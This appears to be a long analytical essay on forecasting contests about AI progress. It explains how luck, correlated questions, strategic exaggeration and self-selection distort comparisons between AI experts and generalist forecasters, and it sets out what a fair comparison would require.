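An expert on one part of an AI question may know little about another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, biology experts and superforecasters predicted how well AI models would do on a virology test, and both groups underestimated the models, according to Epoch AI.

Biologists are well placed to judge how hard a laboratory problem is for a person and whether solving it would help someone cause harm. But how soon a language model will solve it also depends on the model's training and on how much relevant text exists, so expertise in biology doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the test score. Nor does the result show how well AI researchers would have predicted that score. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, a panel could ask AI researchers when models will reach a given score and ask biologists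 how much risk that would create.

### Reading a panel's numbers

LEAP's best-known early result was partly a reporting error. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

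Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how probable each scenario was. An answer of 23% is therefore a predicted share of the vote. In an election, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

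Two experts could both answer 23% and still disagree about what will happen. One might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so see no chance of a majority for it. The other might think there is a 20% chance that almost everyone will choose it and an 80% chance that only a few people will. An expert who expects an average vote share of 23% could give a majority for "rapid" any probability from zero to 46%. The upper limit comes from someone who sees a 46% chance that exactly half the panel will choose it and otherwise expects no votes for it.

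A panellist could also choose the rapid scenario just because it is the closest of the three, even if AI hasn't cured any cancers. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, but the forecasts didn't change. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The organisers had already dropped another question, about AI use in schools, because many people had misunderstood it.

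The eighth wave's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoids this problem. It also relies on the panel's later opinion, but respondents directly estimate the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

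The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because half of 80% is 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and the experts' 75th percentile of 2065.

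## How much of a high placing is luck?

LEAP has not yet ranked its groups by accuracy, while the 2025 survey has a public final leaderboard. But a score in a single contest depends on luck as well as skill, and with only eleven questions, luck can affect the score a lot. The winner of such a contest is probably better than average, but may well not be among the best forecasters who entered.

### Skill plus noise

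A simple model treats each entrant's score as skill plus noise. Skill is the score the person would average over many similar contests. Noise is whatever moved this year's score away from that average, such as a company releasing a model in December instead of January. The share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in skill, called r, ranges from 0, where the ranking is all luck, to 1, where it is all skill.

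Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and r is 0.2. The variance of scores is then 100, of which skill contributes 20, so skill has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. If 400 people enter and their scores follow a bell curve, the top score will typically be about three standard deviations, or 30 points, above the average. When skill and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is that a fifth of any lead comes from skill. For the winner, that is 6 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations of skill, which is roughly the 91st percentile. For a score z standard deviations above the average, the general formula is:

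expected skill, in standard deviations of skill = √r × z

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, because nobody has published an estimate of r for the AI survey. The table shows how much r affects the expected skill percentile of the winner and of someone who just makes the top tenth, at about 41st place.

| Share of variance due to skill (r) | Winner | 41st place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75th percentile | 61st |
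| 0.2 | 91st | 72nd |
| 0.5 | 98th | 82nd |
| 0.8 | Above the 99th | 88th |

These are averages, and any one winner could be far from them. With r at 0.2, there is an 80% chance that the winner's skill is between the 58th and 99th percentiles. The winner has only about an even chance of being in the top tenth for skill, and roughly a one-in-15 chance of being below average.

The survey's real scores did not follow a bell curve. A long tail of very bad scores increases the standard deviation, so the top score was probably less than three standard deviations above the average. Near the top of the leaderboard, small differences in score would separate many people.

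### Why eleven questions are so few

Luck matters a lot in forecasting because moderate errors worsen a score only slightly. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. If every true probability is 50%, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only 0.01 on average, but chance moves it by about 0.1 on each question. Over 11 questions, the second forecaster has a 27% chance of beating the first, which happens if their errors point towards the actual outcome on at least seven. The chance falls to 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

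MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, came first in his department's 2010 tournament on the 64 matches of the football World Cup, with an average Brier score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. His rule of thumb is that a winner who leads by more than 0.02 is almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he was probably lucky. He thinks the top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within about three to five places either way.

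More questions raise r, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If the questions are independent and equally informative, then:

r = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number at which skill and luck contribute equally. If eleven independent questions gave an r of 0.2, k would be 44, and a contest with 100 such questions would have an r of 0.69.

But the survey's questions were not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are quite correlated across AI models, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. Faster progress in capability would also tend to raise revenue and OpenAI's risk ratings, so someone who leaned towards fast progress could be lucky on many questions at once. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which every question is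 a copy of the first and adding more does not help the organisers identify the best forecaster.

A standard formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of extra questions. If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions

If ρ is 0.3, which is again an assumption, eleven questions carry as much information as 2.75 independent ones, and even a thousand would carry only as much as about 3.3. If eleven independent questions would have given an r of 0.2, these eleven would give about 0.06, and the winner's expected skill would fall to about the 77th percentile.

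The true correlation can't be close to 1, because progress was faster than entrants expected on Cybench and slower on SWE-bench Verified. But the organisers never settled the persuasion question, so at most ten questions counted towards the scores.

### Why the best forecaster may not win

The statistician David Aldous found that the winner of a large contest is not always likely to be one of the most accurate entrants. For *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), he simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 yes-or-no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The most accurate entrant always gave the true probability, the least accurate was off by 30 percentage points, and the rest were spread evenly between them. Each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low.

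When only two people compete in this model, the better forecaster usually wins. Someone whose forecasts are 10 points off beats someone who is 15 points off about three times in four. But with 300 entrants, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

The best forecasters give nearly identical answers, so they get nearly identical scores. Even a dozen of them together would have little more chance of producing the winner than one would. The less accurate forecasters make many different errors. Most of them score worse as a result, but there are so many that a few will, by luck, have erred toward the actual outcome on most questions.

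Aldous gives an example in which every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a total squared error of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With ten such people, whose scores are independent here, the chance that at least one does better is about 80%. With 100 of them, it is almost certain.

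The strong form of the paradox requires some entrants to be very close to the true probabilities. Aldous also ran the simulation with errors from 5 to 35 points, from 10 to 40, and from 15 to 45. In those runs, the better forecasters soon became the most likely winners, although the very best still won less often than most people would guess. This milder version probably fits AI contests better, because dozens of entrants seem unlikely to know the true probabilities when the typical forecast of AI revenue is off by almost half.

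Aldous also considers it unrealistic to assume, as his model does, that entrants have no consistent bias and that their errors are independent. In a real contest, people read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors don't cover every possibility as evenly as in his model. He tried a version in which half the entrants always guessed too high and the other half too low. The most accurate entrants tended to win when about as many events happened as the true probabilities implied. When many more or many fewer happened, some of the biased entrants did better. An AI contest between people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress resembles this version, because when progress is surprisingly fast or slow, the side biased in that direction does better.

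The same problem affects questions with numerical answers. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which good forecasters cluster around the most likely value, but the outcome is very uncertain and usually falls far from it. The closest forecast then probably comes from one of the weaker forecasters, whose guesses are more scattered.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring people against the average forecast of the most accurate entrants instead of the outcome. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. Someone who said 6% would normally get a terrible score, but this method might compare their forecast with an estimate of 4%. They tested the method on two past contests, including one from 2023 with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters who answered all of them. The method's scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions better than ordinary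 scores did. However, the method assumes that the questions are independent. In a contest on one year of AI progress, the entrants who appear most accurate might all share a bias that happened to match the outcomes, and the method would then reward people for agreeing with them.

### When exaggerating pays

So far, this section has assumed that forecasters report their real beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, that is the best strategy for someone who wants the best expected score, but someone who wants to come first may do better by exaggerating. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their real beliefs.

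Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does:

| Her forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of winning, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|
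| 80%, her real belief | 0.160 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.183 | 80% |

Her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she forecasts honestly and 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825 if she forecasts 95%. Exaggerating worsens her expected score but quadruples her chance of winning.

This only works if she has a good idea of her rival's forecast. With more rivals, even a rough idea can be enough. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50%, which three people forecast at 10%, 50% and 90%. The person who says 50% is right about the odds but can't win, because one of the others will be closer to the outcome whatever happens.

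When a question asks for a number, entrants can overstate their confidence by giving too narrow an interval. Suppose an entrant honestly expects the best FrontierMath score to be 40%, with an 80% interval from 25% to 55%, and the contest uses a log score with a bell curve. Halving the width of the interval lowers their expected score by 0.8, but it improves their actual score about half the time, by up to 0.7. In a field of 400, some entrants who do this on several questions will be lucky on most of them and finish ahead of equally skilled entrants who gave honest intervals.

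About 77% of entrants' 80% intervals in the AI survey contained the result, so there is little sign that many of them gambled. But a few at the top of the leaderboard could easily have done so without changing the overall figure much.

In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a major Kaggle contest to predict American college basketball results. He told Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

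A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, consider an expert who can predict each event's outcome with 90% confidence, while every rival says 50%. Under the Brier score, an expert who honestly says 90% beats the rivals only if more than 70% of the events go the expected way. An expert who says 70% instead needs only more than 60% to do so. The gain is tiny, because someone who is right 90% of the time will rarely fall below 70% over dozens of questions. But the example disproves the common belief that forecasters always become honest once a contest has enough questions.

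Monroe and colleagues also found that two rivals will stay roughly honest if both think they could win and neither knows much about what the other will forecast. Their proof doesn't cover contests with hundreds of entrants. A fixed entry window also helps keep entrants honest, because nobody can see the standings and adjust their forecasts. MacKay's tournament took forecasts in rounds, and he made his last few more cautious to protect his lead.

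#### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add a lottery. For one question with n entrants, each person's chance of winning is:

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of everyone else's scores)

The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others' scores. In the example with two forecasters, the first has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports her true belief of 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%, so exaggerating no longer helps her.

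With a lottery, however, skill has little influence on who wins. The lottery can at most double anyone's chance, so in a contest with 400 entrants, even a perfect forecaster would have no more than a 0.5% chance of winning a single draw. With several questions, the organisers can hold a draw for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This eventually picks out the best forecaster, but it takes many questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number needed grows as n × log n, where n is the number of entrants, compared with log n when the highest score wins and everyone forecasts honestly.

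The proof uses an extreme case in which every entrant is always certain, but one is always right and the rest are always wrong. Ordinary scoring would identify the perfect forecaster after one question. In large contests with n entrants, the lottery needs more than (n/4) × ln(n) questions, or about 600 for 400 entrants.

Separate draws also guarantee honesty only if entrants believe the questions are independent, and the questions in an AI contest aren't. A single draw based on everyone's average score avoids that problem but brings back the 0.5% limit. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no significant competition has ever used such a lottery. Organisers seem to prefer a winner who earned the highest score, even if the prize tempts people to exaggerate their forecasts.

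A simpler remedy is to pay all forecasters in proportion to their score, which works as long as they care more about the money than about their rank.

### Does skill still show over time?

There is still evidence of forecasting skill. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, for example, stayed accurate in later years. Aldous thinks his simulations are a reason to examine how the project selected its top performers, but the luck in his model can't explain their later accuracy.

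Atanasov and colleagues compared elite forecasters who had qualified by making money in a prediction market with those who had qualified by giving accurate probabilities. In a later season, both groups gave probabilities and were about equally accurate. If the market traders had succeeded only through luck or clever trading, they should have been less accurate than the other group.

Despite this evidence, luck could still have played a large part in the AI survey results, because the Good Judgment Project selected people from thousands of forecasters, using hundreds of questions over several years. In the example above, where r was 0.2 for eleven independent questions, it would be 0.87 for 300. Atanasov and colleagues warn that studies with fewer questions per season may identify top performers less reliably. Peter Wildeford's long record of doing well in forecasting contests is better evidence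 of his skill than his place in this survey.

People who entered both the 2025 and 2026 surveys could provide a direct estimate of r. If their skill stayed the same and their luck in the two years was unrelated, the correlation between their two scores would equal r. With r at 0.2, someone three standard deviations above the average in 2025 should be only about 0.6 above it in 2026, or around 110th out of 400, without having become a worse forecaster.

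The estimate would be imprecise unless many people entered twice. With 100 repeat entrants, the correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.2, so a true value of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The organisers would also have to match each person's entries and allow for the advantage of having entered after the o3 announcement in 2025.

Even a strong correlation between years could be misleading, because people who always expect fast progress will do well twice if progress beats expectations in both years. The organisers could check by separating the questions where high forecasts scored well from those where they didn't. Doing well on both kinds would be much stronger evidence of skill.

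### How many questions would separate experts from generalists?

The difference between two groups' scores also depends on luck. Suppose each group gives one combined forecast on a series of independent yes-or-no questions. Write δ for the typical gap between their forecasts, d for the true difference in their average Brier scores, and N for the number of questions. MacKay shows that chance gives the measured difference a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level, d must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation, so:

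N = (2.8 × δ / d)²

If the groups' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the formula gives:

| True difference in average Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | About 3,100 |
| 0.01 | About 780 |
| 0.02 | About 200 |
| 0.03 | About 90 |

A difference of 0.01 is modest but worthwhile, equal to the gap between a group that always gives the true probability and one that is always 10 points off. These numbers are for true probabilities near 50%, where luck matters most. If every event had a true probability of 10% or 90%, about 280 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01.

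The number of questions needed rises again when questions share a cause. If each year's survey is worth 2.75 independent questions, reaching 780 would take more than 280 years. Adding more benchmarks to the same survey would hardly help, as explained earlier.

Recruiting more entrants wouldn't solve this either. A larger group gives a more precise estimate of how its members did on these particular questions, but everyone faces the same outcomes. In the comparison between entrants with short and long timelines, the p-value of 0.39 accounts for chance differences among the people who entered, but not for the possibility that another year's benchmarks would have favoured the other side. Even a highly significant difference across 400 entrants could reverse the following year.

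LEAP is closer to the necessary size. At five or six a month for three years, it will have about 200 questions, enough to detect a difference of 0.02 if they were all independent yes-or-no questions. But many call for numerical forecasts, have outcomes that share causes, or won't resolve for years, so detection will probably require a larger difference or a longer run.

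## How does self-selection distort the comparison?

Even a contest with hundreds of independent questions could give a misleading comparison of experts and generalists, because entrants choose to take part. They have to hear about the contest, decide to enter, pick questions, choose when to submit their forecasts and, if they want public credit, agree to be named. Someone else then classifies each entrant as an expert or a generalist. Each step can filter the two groups differently, and adding more entrants from the same places doesn't fix the problem.

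### Who hears about the contest?

AI Digest recruited entrants to the 2025 survey mainly through its X account and monthly newsletter, according to Epoch AI. Both reach people who already follow AI. Of those who responded, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in the field. If experience made no difference to accuracy, the average number of people with AI experience in the top 20 would be:

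20 × 0.73 = 14.6

The actual number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 2, and would fall between 11 and 18 about 96% of the time. A top 20 with 18 AI people in it would therefore be compatible with AI experience being useless, even though it might look like a clear loss for outsiders.

Counting the experienced people in the top 20 is also a poor way to detect a real advantage. If experience doubled a person's chance of reaching the top 20, the expected count would rise only from 14.6 to 16.9, because most entrants have experience. The count would exceed 18 only about 16% of the time, so someone looking for an unusually high count would usually miss the advantage.

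The same reasoning applies to the five high finishers whose names are public, all of whom work on AI. Five entrants picked at random would all have some AI experience about 21% of the time. The problem remains under a stricter definition of "expert". About one entrant in seven reported more than five years in AI, so around three such entrants should be in the top 20 by chance, and anything from none to six would be unremarkable.

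Comparing the groups' average scores removes the leaderboard advantage that AI people get from entering in greater numbers. But recruiting through a monthly AI newsletter also affects which non-experts enter. Someone outside the field who reads it probably knows more about AI than most generalist forecasters do. This makes the two groups more alike, so their average scores would probably understate how much working in AI helps.

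### Who decides to enter?

Experts who enter a forecasting contest are likely to enjoy forecasting more than their colleagues do, and to have practised it more. Imagine that someone with neither AI knowledge nor forecasting practice typically misses a benchmark score by 20 percentage points. Working on AI reduces the error by 2 points, and practice reduces it by 6:

| | Practised forecaster | Unpractised forecaster |
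|---|---|---|
| Works on AI | 12 points | 18 points |
| Doesn't work on AI | 14 points | 20 points |

If one AI researcher in ten is practised at forecasting, and practised researchers have an average error of 12 points while the rest have 18, the profession's average error is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.4 points. Practised generalists, with an average error of 14 points, beat that average by 3.4 points. But if only the practised researchers enter the contest, the experts win by 2 points.

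That contest compares forecasters who know AI with forecasters who don't. It correctly measures what knowledge of AI adds for people who already forecast well, but its results would mislead an official choosing between a well-known professor and a superforecaster.

Selective entry makes the AI profession look better at forecasting than it is, but its effect on the gap between the groups depends on who else enters. If half of the people from outside AI are beginners, the outsiders' average error is 17 points and the experts' lead grows to 5, of which 3 points come from practice. The 2025 survey had no question about forecasting experience, so nobody can work out the effect from its answers.

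#### Superforecasters were selected on other subjects

Superforecasters are even less typical of the people they represent. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at 1.5% of a group who had already volunteered to forecast, and most earned the label by forecasting geopolitics. A comparison with AI experts is therefore between people chosen for their accuracy, mostly on another subject, and people chosen for their careers.

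How much this matters depends on how well accuracy carries over between subjects. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between people's scores on geopolitics and on AI were 0.5, the average superforecaster would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average forecaster on AI, or around the 89th percentile. If it were 0.2, the average superforecaster would be around the 69th percentile. These correlations are assumptions, but with any value well below 1, an organiser could find better generalist forecasters of AI by selecting them for their accuracy on AI questions.

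Superforecasters' results may therefore understate how well the best generalists could forecast AI progress and overstate how well ordinary generalists can. An organiser could also select experts by accuracy. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl argues that forecasting platforms are most promising as a way to identify experts, and that they are more reliable for this than looking for a PhD.

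### Which questions do people answer, and when?

Every question in the 2025 survey was optional. Epoch AI counts 380 respondents on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, but 317 on each of the questions about revenue and public opinion. So at least 63 people forecast the benchmark and skipped revenue. The revenue and public opinion questions came last, so people may have skipped them because they were tired. But some may have skipped them because they thought they knew too little, which could change whether experts or generalists win.

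A specialist might score 0.3 above the average entrant on each of the five benchmark questions and 0.3 below on each of the other six questions. If she answers everything, her total is −0.3. If she answers only the benchmark questions and the organisers count skipped questions as zero, her total is 1.5. A generalist who scores 0.1 above average on all eleven gets 1.1, so he beats her if she answers everything but loses if she skips the other six.

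Weak forecasters may skip more questions than strong ones, so skipping doesn't necessarily help specialists overall. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tend to choose to answer more questions than bad ones. Their statistical model could use these choices, along with the forecasts, to estimate people's ability. An analyst who kept only complete entries would therefore probably discard a larger share of the weak forecasters than of the strong ones, and this gap might differ between experts and generalists.

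The organisers could measure self-selection in the AI survey, because they know who skipped which questions. They could also prevent it by assigning questions at random. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly did this by asking participants to answer all the main questions about extinction and catastrophe and a random subset of the others. But Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that participants didn't have to answer every question and most didn't, so they still had some choice.

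Differences in entry date could favour either group. If AI specialists heard about the survey first, more of them would have forecast before the o3 announcement and missed its benchmark results. But Vollmer's call for entries on a forum for AI safety researchers came in the last week, when everyone could see those results. The organisers know when each person entered, so they could compare experts only with non-experts who entered in the same week. The groups would be small, but this would remove most of the distortion.

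### Who agrees to be named, and who chooses the label?

The AI Futures Project published ranks only for staff who had agreed to share their names alongside their forecasts. People who write about AI for a living have more reason to agree than people who forecast as a hobby, because a public record can help their careers. Suppose the top 20 contained ten AI professionals and ten others, and six of the professionals but only two of the others used their names. The published list would then be 75% AI professionals.

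Self-selection probably makes experts look more successful in an AI contest, though the published names can't show by how much. It could instead favour generalists on a general forecasting platform, where a high rank helps a forecaster's reputation more than a scientist's.

Even when every competitor is named, the result can depend on who is labeled an expert and who is labeled a generalist. A top 20 might include eight people who are only AI experts, seven who are only generalist forecasters, and five, like Peter Wildeford, who could be called either. Experts win 13 to 7 if those five count as experts, but generalists win 12 to 8 if they count as generalists. Anyone who assigns the labels after seeing the results can therefore change which group wins, perhaps without meaning to.

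Researchers sometimes broaden the label "expert" because they have too few specialists. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which covers the persuasion tournament's forecasts of spending on AI, uses "XPT expert" for every expert in the tournament, whatever their field, explaining that few AI specialists had answered. About two-thirds of the experts specialized in AI or studied threats to humanity in general, so up to a third came from fields such as nuclear weapons or disease. A reader who sees that "experts" put current spending on the largest training run at $60 million could easily assume that they all knew about AI.

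The label "top forecaster" is no more reliable. Leech and Yagudin mention a result from CSET-Foretell, a tournament run by a research centre at Georgetown University. A team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times as good as that of the official team of "top forecasters". Yagudin may not be a neutral judge of this result, but it shows why a study should report how its forecasters qualified.

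### Should organisers compete in their own contests?

Epoch AI describes the 2025 survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research and then improves much faster. About half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario and helped run the survey, and its staff also entered it. The project says the 2026 survey again focuses on the developments it considers most important to track.

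This gives its staff an advantage. They may have spent months thinking about a subject before other entrants see a question about it, and they are more likely to understand exactly what the wording covers. Organisers from a different background might have asked about export controls, lawsuits or elections, and different people might then have done well.

The results don't suggest that the advantage was large on the subjects closest to the scenario. The named staff did worst on programming and AI research, where they expected too much progress, and particularly well on public opinion. People who write questions about their main interest may know more about it, but they may also be more attached to a theory of how it will develop, so choosing the questions could hurt their accuracy as well as help it.

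It makes sense for specialists to write the questions, because a useful question has to be about something that matters and have a clear answer, and outsiders may struggle with both. They might choose a benchmark that the next model will solve completely, or not realise that a company can raise its score by reporting the best of many attempts.

Organisers also have a good reason to enter. The AI Futures Project says it was useful to record its forecasts for 2025 and compare them with what happened. Banning its staff from the contest would let people who publish influential predictions avoid a public test of their judgement.

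Lifland's anonymity on the leaderboard only partly deals with the conflict of interest. It doesn't remove his knowledge of the questions, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the disputed rulings favoured his forecasts. Organisers could instead publish their forecasts under their own names in a separate, unranked table.

The organisers could measure how much it helps to write the questions by asking outsiders to write half of them. If the organisers' staff ranked much higher on the half they wrote themselves, readers would know to discount their overall placing. The two halves would need to cover similar subjects, since the staff might simply know less about the subjects the outsiders chose.

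### Do invited panels solve the problem?

Inviting people gives organisers more control, but they still choose whom to ask, and the people they ask can refuse. For the persuasion tournament, Karger's team approached university laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to forward the invitation. About 500 people applied. Karger told Rodriguez that the resulting group was "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on forecasts.

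Of the 80 experts the team chose, 32 were AI specialists. The organisers had advertised for people who had studied existential risks. In the previous year, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours working directly on such risks, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Karger accepts criticism that his recruitment was somewhat ad hoc, that many of the experts had links to effective altruism, and that they may have been younger than people usually regarded as experts.

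The overall effect on the experts' estimates of the danger from AI is unclear. Recruiting through communities already worried about AI should have raised them. But Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would have lowered the estimates. He is less concerned about this because the tournament's experts gave answers similar to those of experts in other surveys.

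Some superforecasters also declined to take part. Three told Karger that they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks and that they preferred to spend their time on things like crosswords. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general, so the true disagreement between the groups could be larger than it appeared in the tournament.

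Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Selection could have biased both estimates in the same direction, and averaging them wouldn't correct that.

The effect on short-term accuracy is easier to guess. Joining a forecasting tournament is a more unusual choice for a scientist than for a superforecaster, who already has forecasting as a hobby or second job. About half the experts later dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed were probably unusually keen. Karger isn't very worried about the effect on the final forecasts because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds. But that argument only covers how dropping out affected the forecasts overall, and the experts who stayed may still have been more accurate than those who left.

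If people worried about AI also tended to expect fast progress, the recruitment would have helped the experts on the AI benchmarks.

#### Starting from a fixed list

Karger would have preferred to start with about 2,000 people chosen by a clear rule, invite a sample of them, and report how those who took part compared with the larger group. He cites the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace starts with a list of computer-science authors and asks them for forecasts about AI. Readers then at least know which group the respondents came from.

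Self-selection can remain even with a fixed list, because some people don't reply. AI Impacts' 2022 survey had a response rate of 17%. If 30% of the people on such a list were very worried about AI and 30% of them replied, an overall rate of 17% would mean that only about 11% of the others replied. The worried people would then make up 53% of respondents. Organisers can check whether respondents differ from non-respondents in their jobs or publications, but usually not in their opinions.

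Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP's experts as "carefully chosen", which improves on an open call because outsiders can judge the criteria. But weighting the panel can't correct for traits the organisers didn't measure, such as how much people enjoy forecasting. The highly cited researchers on such a list may also forecast better or worse than typical researchers. Self-selection is less of a concern for the superforecasters, because 60 of the 67 whom LEAP invited took part.

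### What would a fair comparison look like?

The organisers of a fair test would classify people before showing them any questions. They would record each person's work in AI separately from their scored forecasting record, which gives the same four groups as the table of hypothetical errors above. Reporting results for all four groups would show how much AI knowledge helps both practised and unpractised forecasters. It would also prevent either side from claiming the results of people who are both AI experts and practised forecasters.

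The organisers would then invite people at random from existing lists, such as researchers who have published machine-learning papers and forecasting-platform members with long enough track records. Some would refuse, so the organisers would publish each group's response rate. They could also keep the survey short. After many experts dropped out of the persuasion tournament, Karger's team planned a survey of 100 experts for its next study, on nuclear risk, instead of another four-month discussion.

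Everyone would answer the same questions, or a random selection of them if there were too many, within the same few days. Everyone would also receive the same background figures. Since hearing news early is part of being an expert, the organisers could collect one forecast before sharing these figures and another afterwards. If the experts' lead disappeared in the second round, it probably came from knowing more recent facts rather than from understanding the technology better.

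The questions would have to include many on which progress could be slower than expected, so that entrants couldn't win just by always predicting rapid progress. Both specialists and generalists would write the questions, and someone with no connection to the entrants would judge the outcomes. Detecting a difference of 0.02 in the average Brier score could take around 200 independent questions, and probably several years.

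Pay should be equal, although $2,000 might buy more effort from a retired superforecaster than from an engineer at a leading AI company. Recording the time people spend would help separate effort from skill. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about 0.28 standard deviations, not counting the added uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

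Existing studies of AI forecasting meet only some of these conditions:

| Condition | 2025 AI survey | Persuasion tournament | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed before forecasting | AI experience only | Yes | Yes |
| Random invitations | No | No | No |
| Same questions for everyone | Optional | Partly random, but optional | Yes |
| Same date and information | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Enough independent questions | No | No | Not yet |
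| Practised experts reported separately | No | No | No |

The persuasion tournament had the best mix of subjects, but few of the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score by mid-2025 were about AI. LEAP comes closest overall, although it pays superforecasters half as much as experts. It could meet the last condition fairly easily by asking its experts whether they have a scored forecasting record and reporting results separately for those who do.

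Outside AI, the unpublished extension of Sell and colleagues' disease-forecasting contest separately analyzed experts with forecasting experience, but all of its experts had volunteered to forecast.
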